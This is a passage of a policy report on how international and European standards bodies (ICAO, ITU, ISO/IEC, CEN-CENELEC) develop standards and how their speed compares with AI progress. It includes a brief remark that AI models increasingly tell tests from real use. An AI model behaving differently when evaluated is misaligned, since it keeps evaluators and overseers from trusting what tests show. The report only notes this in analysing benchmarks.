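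But ICAO was much slower to apply the standard than to adopt it. The conference had set a target of November 2016, according to WGBH's *U.N. Agency Sets New Standards for Tracking Aircraft in Flight* (2015). An advisory group then recommended a two-year delay to give carriers more time, as 50SkyShades' *ICAO urges delay in compulsory airliner tracking* reported. The standard became applicable in November 2018, four years and eight months after MH370 disappeared. The standards for the wider distress system, which included tracking, were not complete until 2024.

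ICAO's ban on lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft took effect 65 days after its Air Navigation Commission recommended it. These batteries can start fires intense enough to destroy an aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had tested a cargo container packed with 5,000 of them in April 2014 (Lowy, 2016, *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on airliners*). The Commission made its recommendation on 27 January 2016 (National Law Review, 2016, *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo*). The Council agreed on 22 February, and the ban applied from 1 April.

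An amendment to an annex could not have applied that soon, because states must have three months to disapprove it. But ICAO keeps its detailed rules on dangerous goods in separate Technical Instructions, which the Council can change without a disapproval period.

The ban was also narrow, exempting cargo planes and the devices that passengers and crew carry. Aircraft manufacturers had been eager for it, according to Payload Asia, and airlines needed no new equipment because they could comply by refusing shipments. Writing a packaging standard that would make such shipments safe was harder. ICAO (2016) put this off by making the ban temporary and expected to have the standard by 2018.

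| Case | Starting point | Council decision | Applicable | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight plan definitions | Preliminary review, November 2022 | March 2024 | November 2024 | 2 years |
| Remotely piloted aircraft, Part IV | Decision on study group, April 2007 | Spring 2024 | November 2026 | 19 years 7 months |
| Aircraft tracking | Conference recommendation, February 2015 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 3 years 9 months |
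| Lithium battery cargo | Commission's recommendation, January 2016 | February 2016 | April 2016 | 2 months |

The totals are not strictly comparable because their starting points differ. The lithium figure leaves out the reviews by three expert panels that came before the Commission's recommendation. Even ICAO's fast route took nearly two years to get from the 2014 fire test to the ban.

Still, the differences are too large to be explained by the starting points alone. In both fast cases, the members agreed that there was a problem before the formal procedure began, and the new rules required something that most of those affected could already do. The rules for remotely piloted aircraft had neither advantage, and they also depended on each other, since an operator's certificate is of little use without a pilot's licence and a certificate of airworthiness.

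If AI is similar, a temporary ban on one dangerous use could come much faster than a requirement to build a safeguard nobody has developed yet. But a ban needs evidence that members accept, and agreeing on what a language model test means could be harder than observing a battery fire.

### AI at the 2025 Assembly

ICAO's Assembly discussed AI in September and October 2025, mainly as a technology for aviation. Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, wanted ICAO to take a leading role on AI. Several papers called for comprehensive regulatory frameworks. Other states thought that regulation would be premature and that ICAO should first develop a strategic vision and a high-level framework, according to ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025).

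The committee urged caution about being too prescriptive at such an early stage and left the next steps, which would depend partly on extra funding, to the Council. It also agreed not to name any specific innovation in its resolution, so that the text would not need amending whenever technology changed. As a result, the resolution it sent to the full Assembly does not mention AI and gives states no specific guidance on it.

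ICAO had said much the same about unmanned aircraft in 2007. Waiting can be sensible, because an early standard may lock in a poor design. But if AI in aviation followed the timetable of Part IV, the main provisions would become applicable around 2045.

Saudi Arabia's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into ICAO's Work Programs* proposed using AI to speed up ICAO's own work. It suggested that AI could extract the key points from State letters and technical submissions, model safety risks, and analyse operational data as evidence for new SARPs. AI would at first support analysis and decisions rather than contribute directly to safety-related texts, and ICAO would try each application in a controlled setting before relying on it. The committee saw potential benefits in such a structured approach.

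This could save only limited time. Faster processing of comments might shorten the roughly seven months that Amendment 25 spent between the usual comment period and the final review. Better evidence might also help a panel agree sooner. But states would still have three months to comment and another three to disapprove, and officials in each government would still have to decide its position.

### States that cannot keep up

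Many governments complain that ICAO changes its standards too quickly. In its resolution on standards and recommended practices, the ICAO Assembly notes that many states have difficulty "keeping pace with frequent amendments" and asks for a high degree of stability so that national regulations can be stable too.

Amendment 25, for example, became applicable about eight months after adoption, although ICAO thought states might need one to two years to change their regulations. Even a state that began work on the day of adoption could easily miss the date and have to notify ICAO that its rules differed from the standard.

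Standards that require new equipment are even harder to implement. In 2022 the United States complained that some applicability dates had been unachievable from the outset, including those for automatic tracking of aircraft in distress and for cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. Manufacturers have to design and produce the equipment, regulators have to write and enforce requirements, and service providers have to build the supporting systems. A delay in any of these can hold up the rest. The United States suggested that ICAO issue some provisions as Recommended Practices first and turn them into standards later, or divide a broad standard into smaller ones with staggered dates.

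Smaller administrations struggle to answer ICAO's State letters. At the 2025 Assembly, New Zealand and Australia, supported by other Asia-Pacific states, presented a survey in which governments in the region reported receiving too many letters and having too few experts to deal with them. Their proposal had overwhelming support, and ICAO's staff promised to label the letters by priority. Amendment 25 drew 63 replies, and some of the 130 states that did not reply may have lacked the staff to form a view. Fewer states would probably reply if the consultation were shorter.

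A standard for frontier models might avoid part of this lag, because only a few companies develop them. Governments would still have to change their rules and find people who can check compliance, and many would start with less expertise than they have in aviation.

The 2025 Assembly also supported a review to find obsolete or needlessly prescriptive standards. Its Technical Commission agreed to extend the update cycle of ICAO's long-term Global Air Navigation Plan to six years, after Peru asked for more time to revise national plans. Singapore and Thailand, which had wanted ICAO to lead on AI, were among the states asking for a more stable framework for carrying out the plan, according to ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026).

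## How the ITU studies and approves a standard

Telecommunications companies pressed the ITU for faster standards long before AI was a concern, and the ITU responded by cutting its approval time from years to weeks. Its experience gives some idea of how much a faster approval procedure could help with AI.

### The study period

ITU organises its standardisation work in four-year study periods. At the start of each period, member states meet at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets each study group's remit and the topics, called Questions, that the group will work on. The last assembly met in New Delhi in October 2024, and the next is due in 2028, according to ITU's *WTSA-24 Actions* (2025).

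The study groups draft the standards. A Question is broad enough that a group can begin a new standard under it partway through the period, and the group can normally approve the finished Recommendation without waiting for the assembly.

The four-year cycle therefore limits ITU's structure more than its output. The 2024 assembly merged Study Groups 9 and 16, according to a list of proposals from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2024). Unfinished AI standards from Study Group 16 passed to a new Study Group 21, which had one of them ready for approval by late January 2025.

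### The alternative approval process

Most texts go through the alternative approval process set out in Recommendation A.8. ITU (2023) described the steps in a working text for a revision of A.8. The edition in force since January 2024 did not change the process, according to ITU (2024).

The process starts with "consent", a study group's agreement that a draft is mature enough to proceed. ITU's secretariat then posts the text and opens a four-week last call, during which member states and sector members (mostly companies) can comment. If nobody sends anything more than typographical corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote when the last call ends.

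A single company can stop this automatic approval by asking for a change. The study group's chair then either sends the draft to the next meeting, if one is close, or asks experts to resolve the comments first. The comments are normally compiled within two weeks, but A.8 sets no limit on how long the experts may take to resolve them. The revised text usually goes through a three-week additional review, and if anyone still wants a change, the study group has to settle the matter at a meeting.

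At that meeting the members try to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If they fail, the text still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. Companies cannot block a text on this route, although the states are supposed to consult them first. An unsure state can ask for another four weeks after the meeting to decide, and a member with milder doubts can have them noted in the Recommendation. If the text fails, the chair can reopen the last call without seeking consent again.

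A state acting alone has one other option, which is to declare at the meeting that the text has policy or regulatory implications. The text then moves to the slower traditional process, even if no one else agrees. A.8 prescribes the same move if there is merely a doubt about whether the text has such implications.

### The traditional approval process

ITU must formally consult member states on texts with policy or regulatory implications (ITU, 2006). According to ITU, the texts that required this consultation in early 2025 included guidelines on the misuse of telephone numbers and on economic policy for connected devices.

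The rules are in section 9 of Resolution 1, the assembly's rules of procedure. A study group first "determines" that a draft is ready. The secretariat then asks all member states whether the group may consider the draft for approval at its next meeting, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. At that meeting, a single member state can block approval by opposing it.

The whole procedure takes about nine months, compared with about eight weeks for the alternative process, according to The IT Law Wiki, a reference site. According to ITU, study groups usually met every nine months before the reform, so waiting for the next meeting probably takes up much of the time.

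ITU Recommendations are non-binding whichever approval route they take. Yet on regulatory subjects, ITU requires more agreement than ICAO or ISO, where a single member cannot block a standard.

In AI safety, a text on how to measure a model's abilities can take the fast route, but a text requiring developers to withhold any model that failed the measurement would almost certainly have regulatory implications. ITU could in principle approve the test quickly and leave national legislators to impose the requirement, but a state that opposed such a requirement could declare that the test had regulatory implications too.

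### From four years to ten weeks

The usual history of how the ITU sped up its standards process comes from *ITU-T accelerates standards process* (Gardner, 2002). Gardner worked for an optical fibre company and took part in one of the study groups.

| Period | Typical approval time |
|---|---|
| Until 1988 | Approval only at the end of each four-year study period |
| 1989–1993 | 2 years |
| 1993–1996 | 18 months |
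| 1996–2000 | 9 months |
| From 2001 | As little as 10 weeks |

Under the oldest system, a text that was ready in the first year of a study period could wait three years for approval. Printing and distribution then usually took another year, according to Lightwave's *Changes in ITU document approval*.

The assembly adopted the alternative process in October 2000. In 2001, its first year, ITU approved more than 100 Recommendations this way, 78 per cent of them in under 12 weeks and 59 per cent in under eight. The first two took about a month, from the opening of their last call on 29 January to 1 March, when the study group's managers declared them approved, according to Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* (2001). ITU's *Standards approval* now gives an average of two months and a minimum of five weeks.

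The ITU saved most of this time by removing waits for meetings. Before the reform, the final stages could not begin until the next study group meeting. Now members can comment electronically, and most texts need no further meeting after consent. The reform also gave companies, whose experts were writing most of the standards, a formal say in approving them. But agreement on the reform was slow, and the assembly adopted the new process six years after the 1994 Kyoto conference that led to the idea.

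The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the accounts differ. ITU says approval and publication took around four years until the mid-1990s, but Gardner says the four-year wait ended in 1988. Lightwave reports that the procedure introduced in 1988 took 18 months, whereas Gardner says two years, and it calls the earlier four years a document *writing* cycle. The ten weeks are counted only from consent, so some of the apparent improvement may come from measuring from a later point in the process.

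### How long the drafting takes

ITU publishes dates for individual standards, which show how long each took to reach consent. Two of these standards concern foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. F.748.44 covers benchmarks for these models, and F.748.77 is a general framework for assessing them. The dates come from ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024) and the approval records for both standards, except the older framework's starting date, which comes from ITU's work programme.

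| | F.748.44, benchmarks | F.748.77, general framework |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as a work item | 19 June 2024 | 22 August 2023 |
| Consent | 24 January 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| Approval | 16 March 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
| Days from registration to consent | 219 | 787 |
| Days from consent to approval | 51 | 58 |
| Approval as a share of the total | 19% | 7% |

Approval took about the same time for both texts, but drafting the framework took more than three and a half times as long as drafting the benchmark standard. ITU registered the framework, the more general of the two, ten months before the benchmark standard and approved it nine months after. ITU published the framework on 11 March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026), which brought the total time to more than two and a half years.

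Registration can also come after work has begun. A notice about the benchmark standard, ITU's *LS/i on initiation of new work item F.FDM-AC-BK* (2024), was online by 3 May 2024, nearly seven weeks before the registration date. Two standards are too few to give an average, but they show that "two months" can be a small part of the time a standard takes.

Both texts have the status "A", which ITU's *About AAP* defines as approved as seen during last call, so no comment led to a change in either one. The approval stage could hardly have been shorter under the rules, since the last call took up half of it. It is hard to know why members were silent. They may have been satisfied with the drafts or had no one free to read them.

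If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it grew about 120-fold between the framework's registration and its approval. It would have grown about 90-fold even if approval had been instant, and about 420-fold if approval had taken the nine months of the traditional process. The fast route was clearly worth having, but ITU would gain almost nothing by making it faster.

In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, based on remarks from March 2025, ITU deputy secretary-general Lamanauskas was more optimistic. He contrasted slow legal frameworks with technical standards that are "agile, swift and flexible" enough to keep up with private innovation. The benchmark standard, which took nine months from registration, offers some support for this view, but the framework does not.

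### What F.748.44 requires and how it has aged

F.748.44 sets out how to build and run a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Its table of contents lists requirements in six areas: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Other parts cover test datasets, methods and tools, and scoring by computer or by people. The datasets include multiple-choice and subjective questions at several levels of difficulty, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*.

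Its stated purpose is mainly commercial. According to ITU's summary, it can help companies analyse and improve their models and help users choose products. The 2024 project description had also called for evaluation "at the society level" to understand the potential risks of foundation models, but the summary of the approved text does not mention risk. Reliability and robustness matter for safety, but a model can do well on both and still give competent help to someone planning an attack.

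ITU still lists the first edition as in force. Its six areas are general enough to apply to current models, and its structure can remain useful even as models improve a great deal. Suppose a laboratory used that structure in early 2025 to write a test, and the best models got the hardest questions wrong nine times out of ten. By late 2026 new models might answer most of those questions correctly, as happened with *Humanity's Last Exam*. The laboratory would have to write harder questions, but ITU would not have to change the Recommendation.

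The omissions in F.748.44 date it more than its contents do. None of its headings covers long tasks, tool use or dangerous capabilities. ITU approved it in the same month that METR introduced its time-horizon measure. ITU also approved a separate Recommendation that month, F.748.46, on requirements and evaluation methods for AI agents, according to AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* (2024), so the gap partly reflects how ITU divides the subject. But models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use, and this affects any benchmark, including one that follows F.748.44 exactly.

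A revision of F.748.44 would probably have to wait until March 2027, because A.8 advises against amending a new text for at least two years in most cases, to keep standards stable. The guideline makes exceptions for additions that complement the original agreement and for significant errors or omissions. A study group that wanted to add tests of dangerous capabilities could argue that either exception applies, if no state objected that the subject was regulatory.

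### What ITU's other AI standards concern

ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) gives a total of more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development, as of March 2026. A year earlier, Lamanauskas had counted 120 published standards and 130 in development. The number of standards may have grown by less than the difference between these totals, because the later total includes publications that are not standards.

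Most of the ITU's work on AI concerns the use of AI in telecommunications and multimedia, or the systems that AI runs on. Study groups are writing standards for managing networks with AI, predicting the quality of phone calls, compressing images and running smart cities. Study Group 21 alone has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. Their subjects include detecting how drivers behave, labelling data and running foundation models on phones, tablets and robots.

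Much of this work concerns how systems connect, where companies have their own reasons to agree and ITU has long experience. Study Group 17 comes closest to addressing the hazards of frontier models. It has begun work on security threats from AI agents and on ways to establish an agent's identity. An agreed method of identifying agents could be useful for safety, since investigators need to know whose agent did what, but it would not show whether the model behind the agent was safe to release.

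### What the Doha conference decided

ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years and is separate from the standardisation assembly. The 2026 conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reported that in the opening speech Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's secretary-general, asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies advancing faster than institutions could adapt.

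Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. On AI, they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices that make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these among the conference's main priorities, along with submarine cables and lunar communications. The list contains no limits on frontier models or deadlines for AI standards.

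Before the conference, members made six proposals to change Resolution 214, ITU's 2022 resolution on AI. The United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, and the published priorities do not show what happened to the American proposal. If it passed as proposed, ITU could probably keep writing technical AI standards but would lose much of its basis for work on safety rules.

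The Doha decisions set ITU's strategic and financial plans for four years, so they will normally stand until the next conference in 2030. Study groups can still start new standards within their remits. Changing the approval rules is harder. The 2024 assembly received three regional proposals to revise Resolution 1 and asked an advisory group to bring any agreed changes to the 2028 assembly. ITU lists this task as low priority in its work programme. Until the rules change, any AI text that ITU considers regulatory will probably need about nine months for approval after drafting, and a meeting at which no state objects.

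## How AI standards have fared at ISO, IEC and the European bodies

ICAO's members have not yet decided what to do about AI, and most of ITU's AI standards concern networks and multimedia. ISO and IEC have done more on AI safety, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have had to write AI standards under a legal deadline. The record of these four bodies is the most direct evidence of how well standard setting by consensus copes with AI.

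### The stages at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating member countries and 25 observers. Every full standard goes through the same stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | None set |
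| Committee | Committee members comment on the draft | 8 weeks, but the stage is optional |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks, but a draft that needs no technical changes can skip it |
| Publication | ISO or IEC edits the text and publishes it | A few weeks |

The votes and consultations add up to 40 weeks, or about nine months, if the committee skips none of them. The committee spends the rest of the time writing the draft and dealing with comments.

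A committee chooses a track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. The clock starts when members approve the proposal, so time spent preparing it doesn't count. On the 18-month track, the remaining votes and consultations take about 28 weeks, which leaves the experts roughly 50 weeks to write and argue. The same steps leave them about two and a half years on the 36-month track.

ISO and IEC also have ways to publish sooner. When a subject is still developing, or members cannot agree on a full standard, a committee can issue a Technical Specification, which needs a two-thirds vote in the committee but no enquiry among all national bodies. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) needs only a simple majority in the committee.

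"PAS" also names a route by which a recognised outside organisation can put its own finished specification to a vote of the national bodies. SPDX, an open-source format for listing a piece of software's components, became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2021. The fast-track procedure works similarly for existing standards, which go straight to the enquiry vote.

The two outside routes save the most time because someone else has already written the draft. Roberts and Ziosi still consider them slow compared with AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. A specification that one company or consortium has refined for years may reach the national bodies with most of its important choices already made.

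### Four to five years for risk management

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum complained that the AI risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, took four to five years to develop. The committee responsible, SC 42, first met in April 2018, and ISO published the standard in February 2023, so development took at most four years and ten months. Meserole's range is right if the standard was among the committee's first projects.

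Even four years would be a year longer than ISO's slowest track. Part of the difference may come from counting the months before members approved the project. Roberts and Ziosi point out that very little information about standards-making is public, and that many institutions don't disclose who proposed a standard or who helped write it. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling how much of the time was spent on disagreement and how much on waiting for the next meeting.

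ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, followed in December 2023. That was five years and eight months after the committee first met, but work on 42001 began later, so this is a much looser upper limit on how long the standard took to develop.

SC 42 first met before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, and ISO published the risk management standard about two months after ChatGPT came out. The standard was still largely applicable because it describes a process. It adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI and sets out how to identify, assess and treat risks, whichever models an organisation uses. A standard that prescribed tests for the models of 2018 would have been obsolete by the time it was published.

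### Fairness standards for an older kind of AI

Some of SC 42's other work has aged less well. Roberts and Ziosi found that experts had written standards on fairness largely for classification systems, which sort things into categories. Software that accepts or rejects job applicants is an example. An auditor can check such a system by comparing selection rates. If it accepts 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of possible discrimination.

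ISO/IEC TS 12791, a Technical Specification on treating unwanted bias, came out in 2024, when language models were already in wide use, but Roberts and Ziosi note that it does not specifically address them. A language model that drafts job references or answers questions about history has no selection rate. It can still treat groups unfairly, for example by describing equally good candidates in different terms, so an auditor needs another way to detect bias.

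A faster procedure would not have fully solved this problem, because researchers have not settled how to measure fairness in language models. Bias in classification systems is well researched, and several techniques exist for reducing it. But language models are larger, change often and underlie many different products, so even finding the source of a bias is hard. Nobody has yet shown that a method works for them, so committee members can hardly agree on one.

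They also disagree about values. One of the 50 interviewees said that a system following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK because of British equality law. A 2021 technical report by ISO and IEC avoided such disputes by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness. That made agreement easier, but the report offers little guidance to a company that wants to know what is fair.

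Turnover among participants causes some of the delay. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months, the length of ISO's shortest track, to become comfortable in the process. Many participants cannot attend regularly, so new people join and reopen questions that the others had nearly settled. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work for this reason.

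Large technology companies have far more capacity to take part than civil society groups. One interviewee contrasted people whom large companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some companies place experts on several national committees at once, which gives them more influence than ISO's rule of one vote per country suggests.

But interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. These companies have no tradition of standards work and little reason to start, since their models work well without a common standard. They prefer faster organisations, such as Meserole's Frontier Model Forum, which publish guidance that often serves the same purpose. Without these developers, committees have to write standards for frontier models with little help from the people who know them best.

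The number of competing documents also discourages adoption, and participants described feeling overwhelmed. A certificate for a particular language model may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it. Certifying the organisation instead avoids this problem, which may be one reason Anthropic and others use ISO/IEC 42001.

Roberts and Ziosi picked their interviewees to cover a wide range of views, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common each problem is. Some interviewees also had a stake in the answer because they make standards or work for rival organisations. The study is more useful for explaining how delays arise than for measuring them.

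### Europe's deadline

The EU's AI Act provides a better measure, because the standards supporting it had deadlines. The Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

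The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

Neither date was realistic. The Commission now says that a European standard takes six years to develop on average, yet it had asked for a whole set of standards on a new subject in under two years. The August deadline was even less realistic, because national bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, and in June no AI draft had reached that stage. The first reached it on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Commission's page on AI standardisation.

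That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work. A draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a second, formal vote. A small group of experts would also finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

One of the European standards, EN 18286, has been completed so far. It sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities an AI provider uses to control its work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system. The other standards, which cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development in October 2026.

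The first standard to be ready covers how an organisation works. A company that builds software to screen job applicants can now use a harmonised standard to show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy, but no harmonised standard specifies how to test accuracy or what result is good enough.

### Where the 41 months went

EN 18286 began to give companies a presumption of conformity 41 months after the Commission's request. The dates of its adoption and legal effect come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

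| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | |
| Publication of the AI Act | 12 July 2024 | 14 |
| Start of the enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 16 |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | 8 |
| Legal effect as a harmonised standard | 14 October 2026 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 |

During the first 14 months, the law was not final. The experts could start on the general structure, but the legal requirements they were writing the standard for might still change. Most of the uncertainty had gone by December 2023, when the Council and the Parliament reached a political agreement, so the drafters probably did not lose the full 14 months. But the Commission could hardly have asked for the standards much later if it wanted them ready before the law applied.

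Legal vetting took the last three months. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it meets the request and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Consultants working for the Commission also assess drafts at earlier stages, so vetting probably took up some of the drafting time.

That leaves exactly two years between the publication of the Act and the adoption of EN 18286, which matches ISO's middle track and is about how long ICAO takes to get from a proposal to adoption. Experts had to write the standard in that time as well as agree on it, so agreement accounts for at most about three-fifths of the total.

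EN 18286 is also the most favourable case, since every other standard in the set is taking longer. Its experts could borrow from quality management standards that companies have used for decades. They had less to borrow for bias or human oversight, where the standards have to protect fundamental rights in every sector from schools to border control. That breadth probably explains some of the delay to the other standards, but the dates do not show how much.

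Europe also got less help from ISO and IEC than it might have. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some international AI standards directly, but that experts judged others inadequate for the AI Act. The risk management standard, for example, builds on ISO's general guidance, which defines risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage the risk that a lending model poses to its profits well and still refuse loans unfairly.

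Waiting for a ballot can delay a standard even after consensus. In autumn 2025 a draft international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached consensus but was still some weeks from a vote. EN 18286, which the Europeans had written themselves, reached the enquiry stage first, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A year later logging still had no harmonised standard.

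### A voluntary standard delays a law

The EU responded to the missing standards by postponing the law's rules for high-risk AI. In July 2026 it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

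According to the regulation, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were delayed and because member states were late in setting up the authorities and the systems for checking that products comply. The original dates might therefore have slipped even if the standards had been on time.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the high-risk rules could have applied without them, but the EU decided that complying without standards was too much to ask of providers. The lack of standards therefore helped delay binding protections by 12 to 16 months.

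The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later. They also used it to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators therefore proposed, adopted and applied a new rule in less time than CEN and CENELEC took to draft one standard, whereas Marchant assumes in arguing for soft law that legislation is slower.

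The comparison slightly favors the legislators, because postponing a deadline requires no technical work and few people wanted to defend "nudification" apps. ICAO's ban on battery shipments was quick for similar reasons. The Omnibus ban also leaves the hard technical question open, because it requires providers of other image generators to take "reasonable and adequate" safety measures but doesn't specify exactly what they are.

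None of these standards deals specifically with frontier models. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards to support them, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would have legal effect in June 2030.

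### Common specifications

The European Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, through an implementing act as an alternative to a harmonised standard. It can do so when it has requested a standard and the European standards bodies have produced none, or one it considers inadequate, according to *Omnibus packages* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

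The AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give companies that follow them the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Adopting them requires the support of a committee of member state representatives, which decides by qualified majority, but not a consensus of experts and national bodies. The Commission had grounds to consider common specifications once CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, but for the high-risk rules as a whole, the EU chose to wait.

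Common specifications would save some time on agreement, but the people qualified to write them are largely the same experts who are writing the standards. The Commission could try to reuse their drafts, but standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and earn money by selling them. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes the copyright issue as unresolved and argues that the EU must deal with it if common specifications are to be accessible and compatible with international rules.

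The Commission has proposed extending common specifications to more of its product laws. Kommerskollegium warns that doing so before the EU reforms its standardisation system could create fragmentation and uncertainty. The proposal could also weaken the standards bodies, because companies that expect the Commission to step in have less reason to spend years in a committee. But the prospect of intervention might equally push members to settle their differences.

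### From six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Under certain conditions, it would also allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. Companies could also use "interim deliverables" to support a claim that they comply with a law while the full standard is in development.

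At METR's slowest doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete would still grow about 120-fold in four years, compared with about 1,200-fold in six. The reform would help, but EN 18286 was late even though it took less than three and a half years under the existing rules.

Interim deliverables might do more for AI than the lower average. The draft of EN 18286 that went out for enquiry in October 2025 was presumably fairly complete. If companies could have relied on it from then, they would have had some guidance almost a year before the finished standard took legal effect. They would also have risked building their procedures around a text that later changed. That risk seems tolerable for a quality management system, but a company that had redesigned a model to pass a draft test would lose more if the test changed.

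Reform is slow too. The Commission announced the revision in January 2025 and opened a public consultation that September (European Commission, 2025). It then took more than a year to publish the proposal, which now goes to the Parliament and the Council. The 2012 regulation took about 17 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the new one would pass in early 2028, after the AI Act's first high-risk rules have begun to apply.

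Interested groups have broadly welcomed the proposal. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach says in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) that the present system has adapted too little to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups support the aims but want stronger representation for small firms. The European Ombudsman has separately asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are made.

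The proposal would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission expects this to bring in more expertise, but it may also slow the work, as some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees found.

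## Why consensus takes time and what it buys

The Commission's reform would give European standards bodies clearer deadlines and more routes to publication, but members who want different things could still delay one another. Economists who study standards committees attribute much of the delay to bargaining. They use models to estimate when waiting is wasteful and when it leads to a better standard.

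### The war of attrition

Suppose two groups of companies want a standard for reporting dangerous behaviour by AI models, and each has written a draft that suits its own systems. Both groups would rather have either draft than no standard. Under a consensus rule each can block the other, so each holds out, hoping the other will give up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) trace the model to evolutionary biology and describe several versions.

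In the simplest version, the winner gains W, the loser gains a smaller amount L, and each month of deadlock costs each side c. Waiting one more month costs a side c. If the other side yields at a monthly rate λ, waiting also brings an expected gain of λ(W − L). The two balance when

λ = c/(W − L)

Both sides keep fighting only if each is indifferent between waiting and yielding, so each yields at a rate of c/(W − L). Because either side can end the deadlock by yielding, it ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is (W − L)/(2c).

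If winning is worth 12 more than losing and each side loses 1 for every month of delay, each side yields at a rate of one-twelfth a month and the expected delay is six months. Doubling the stakes to 24 doubles the expected delay to a year. Even with the smaller stakes, about one deadlock in seven would last more than a year.

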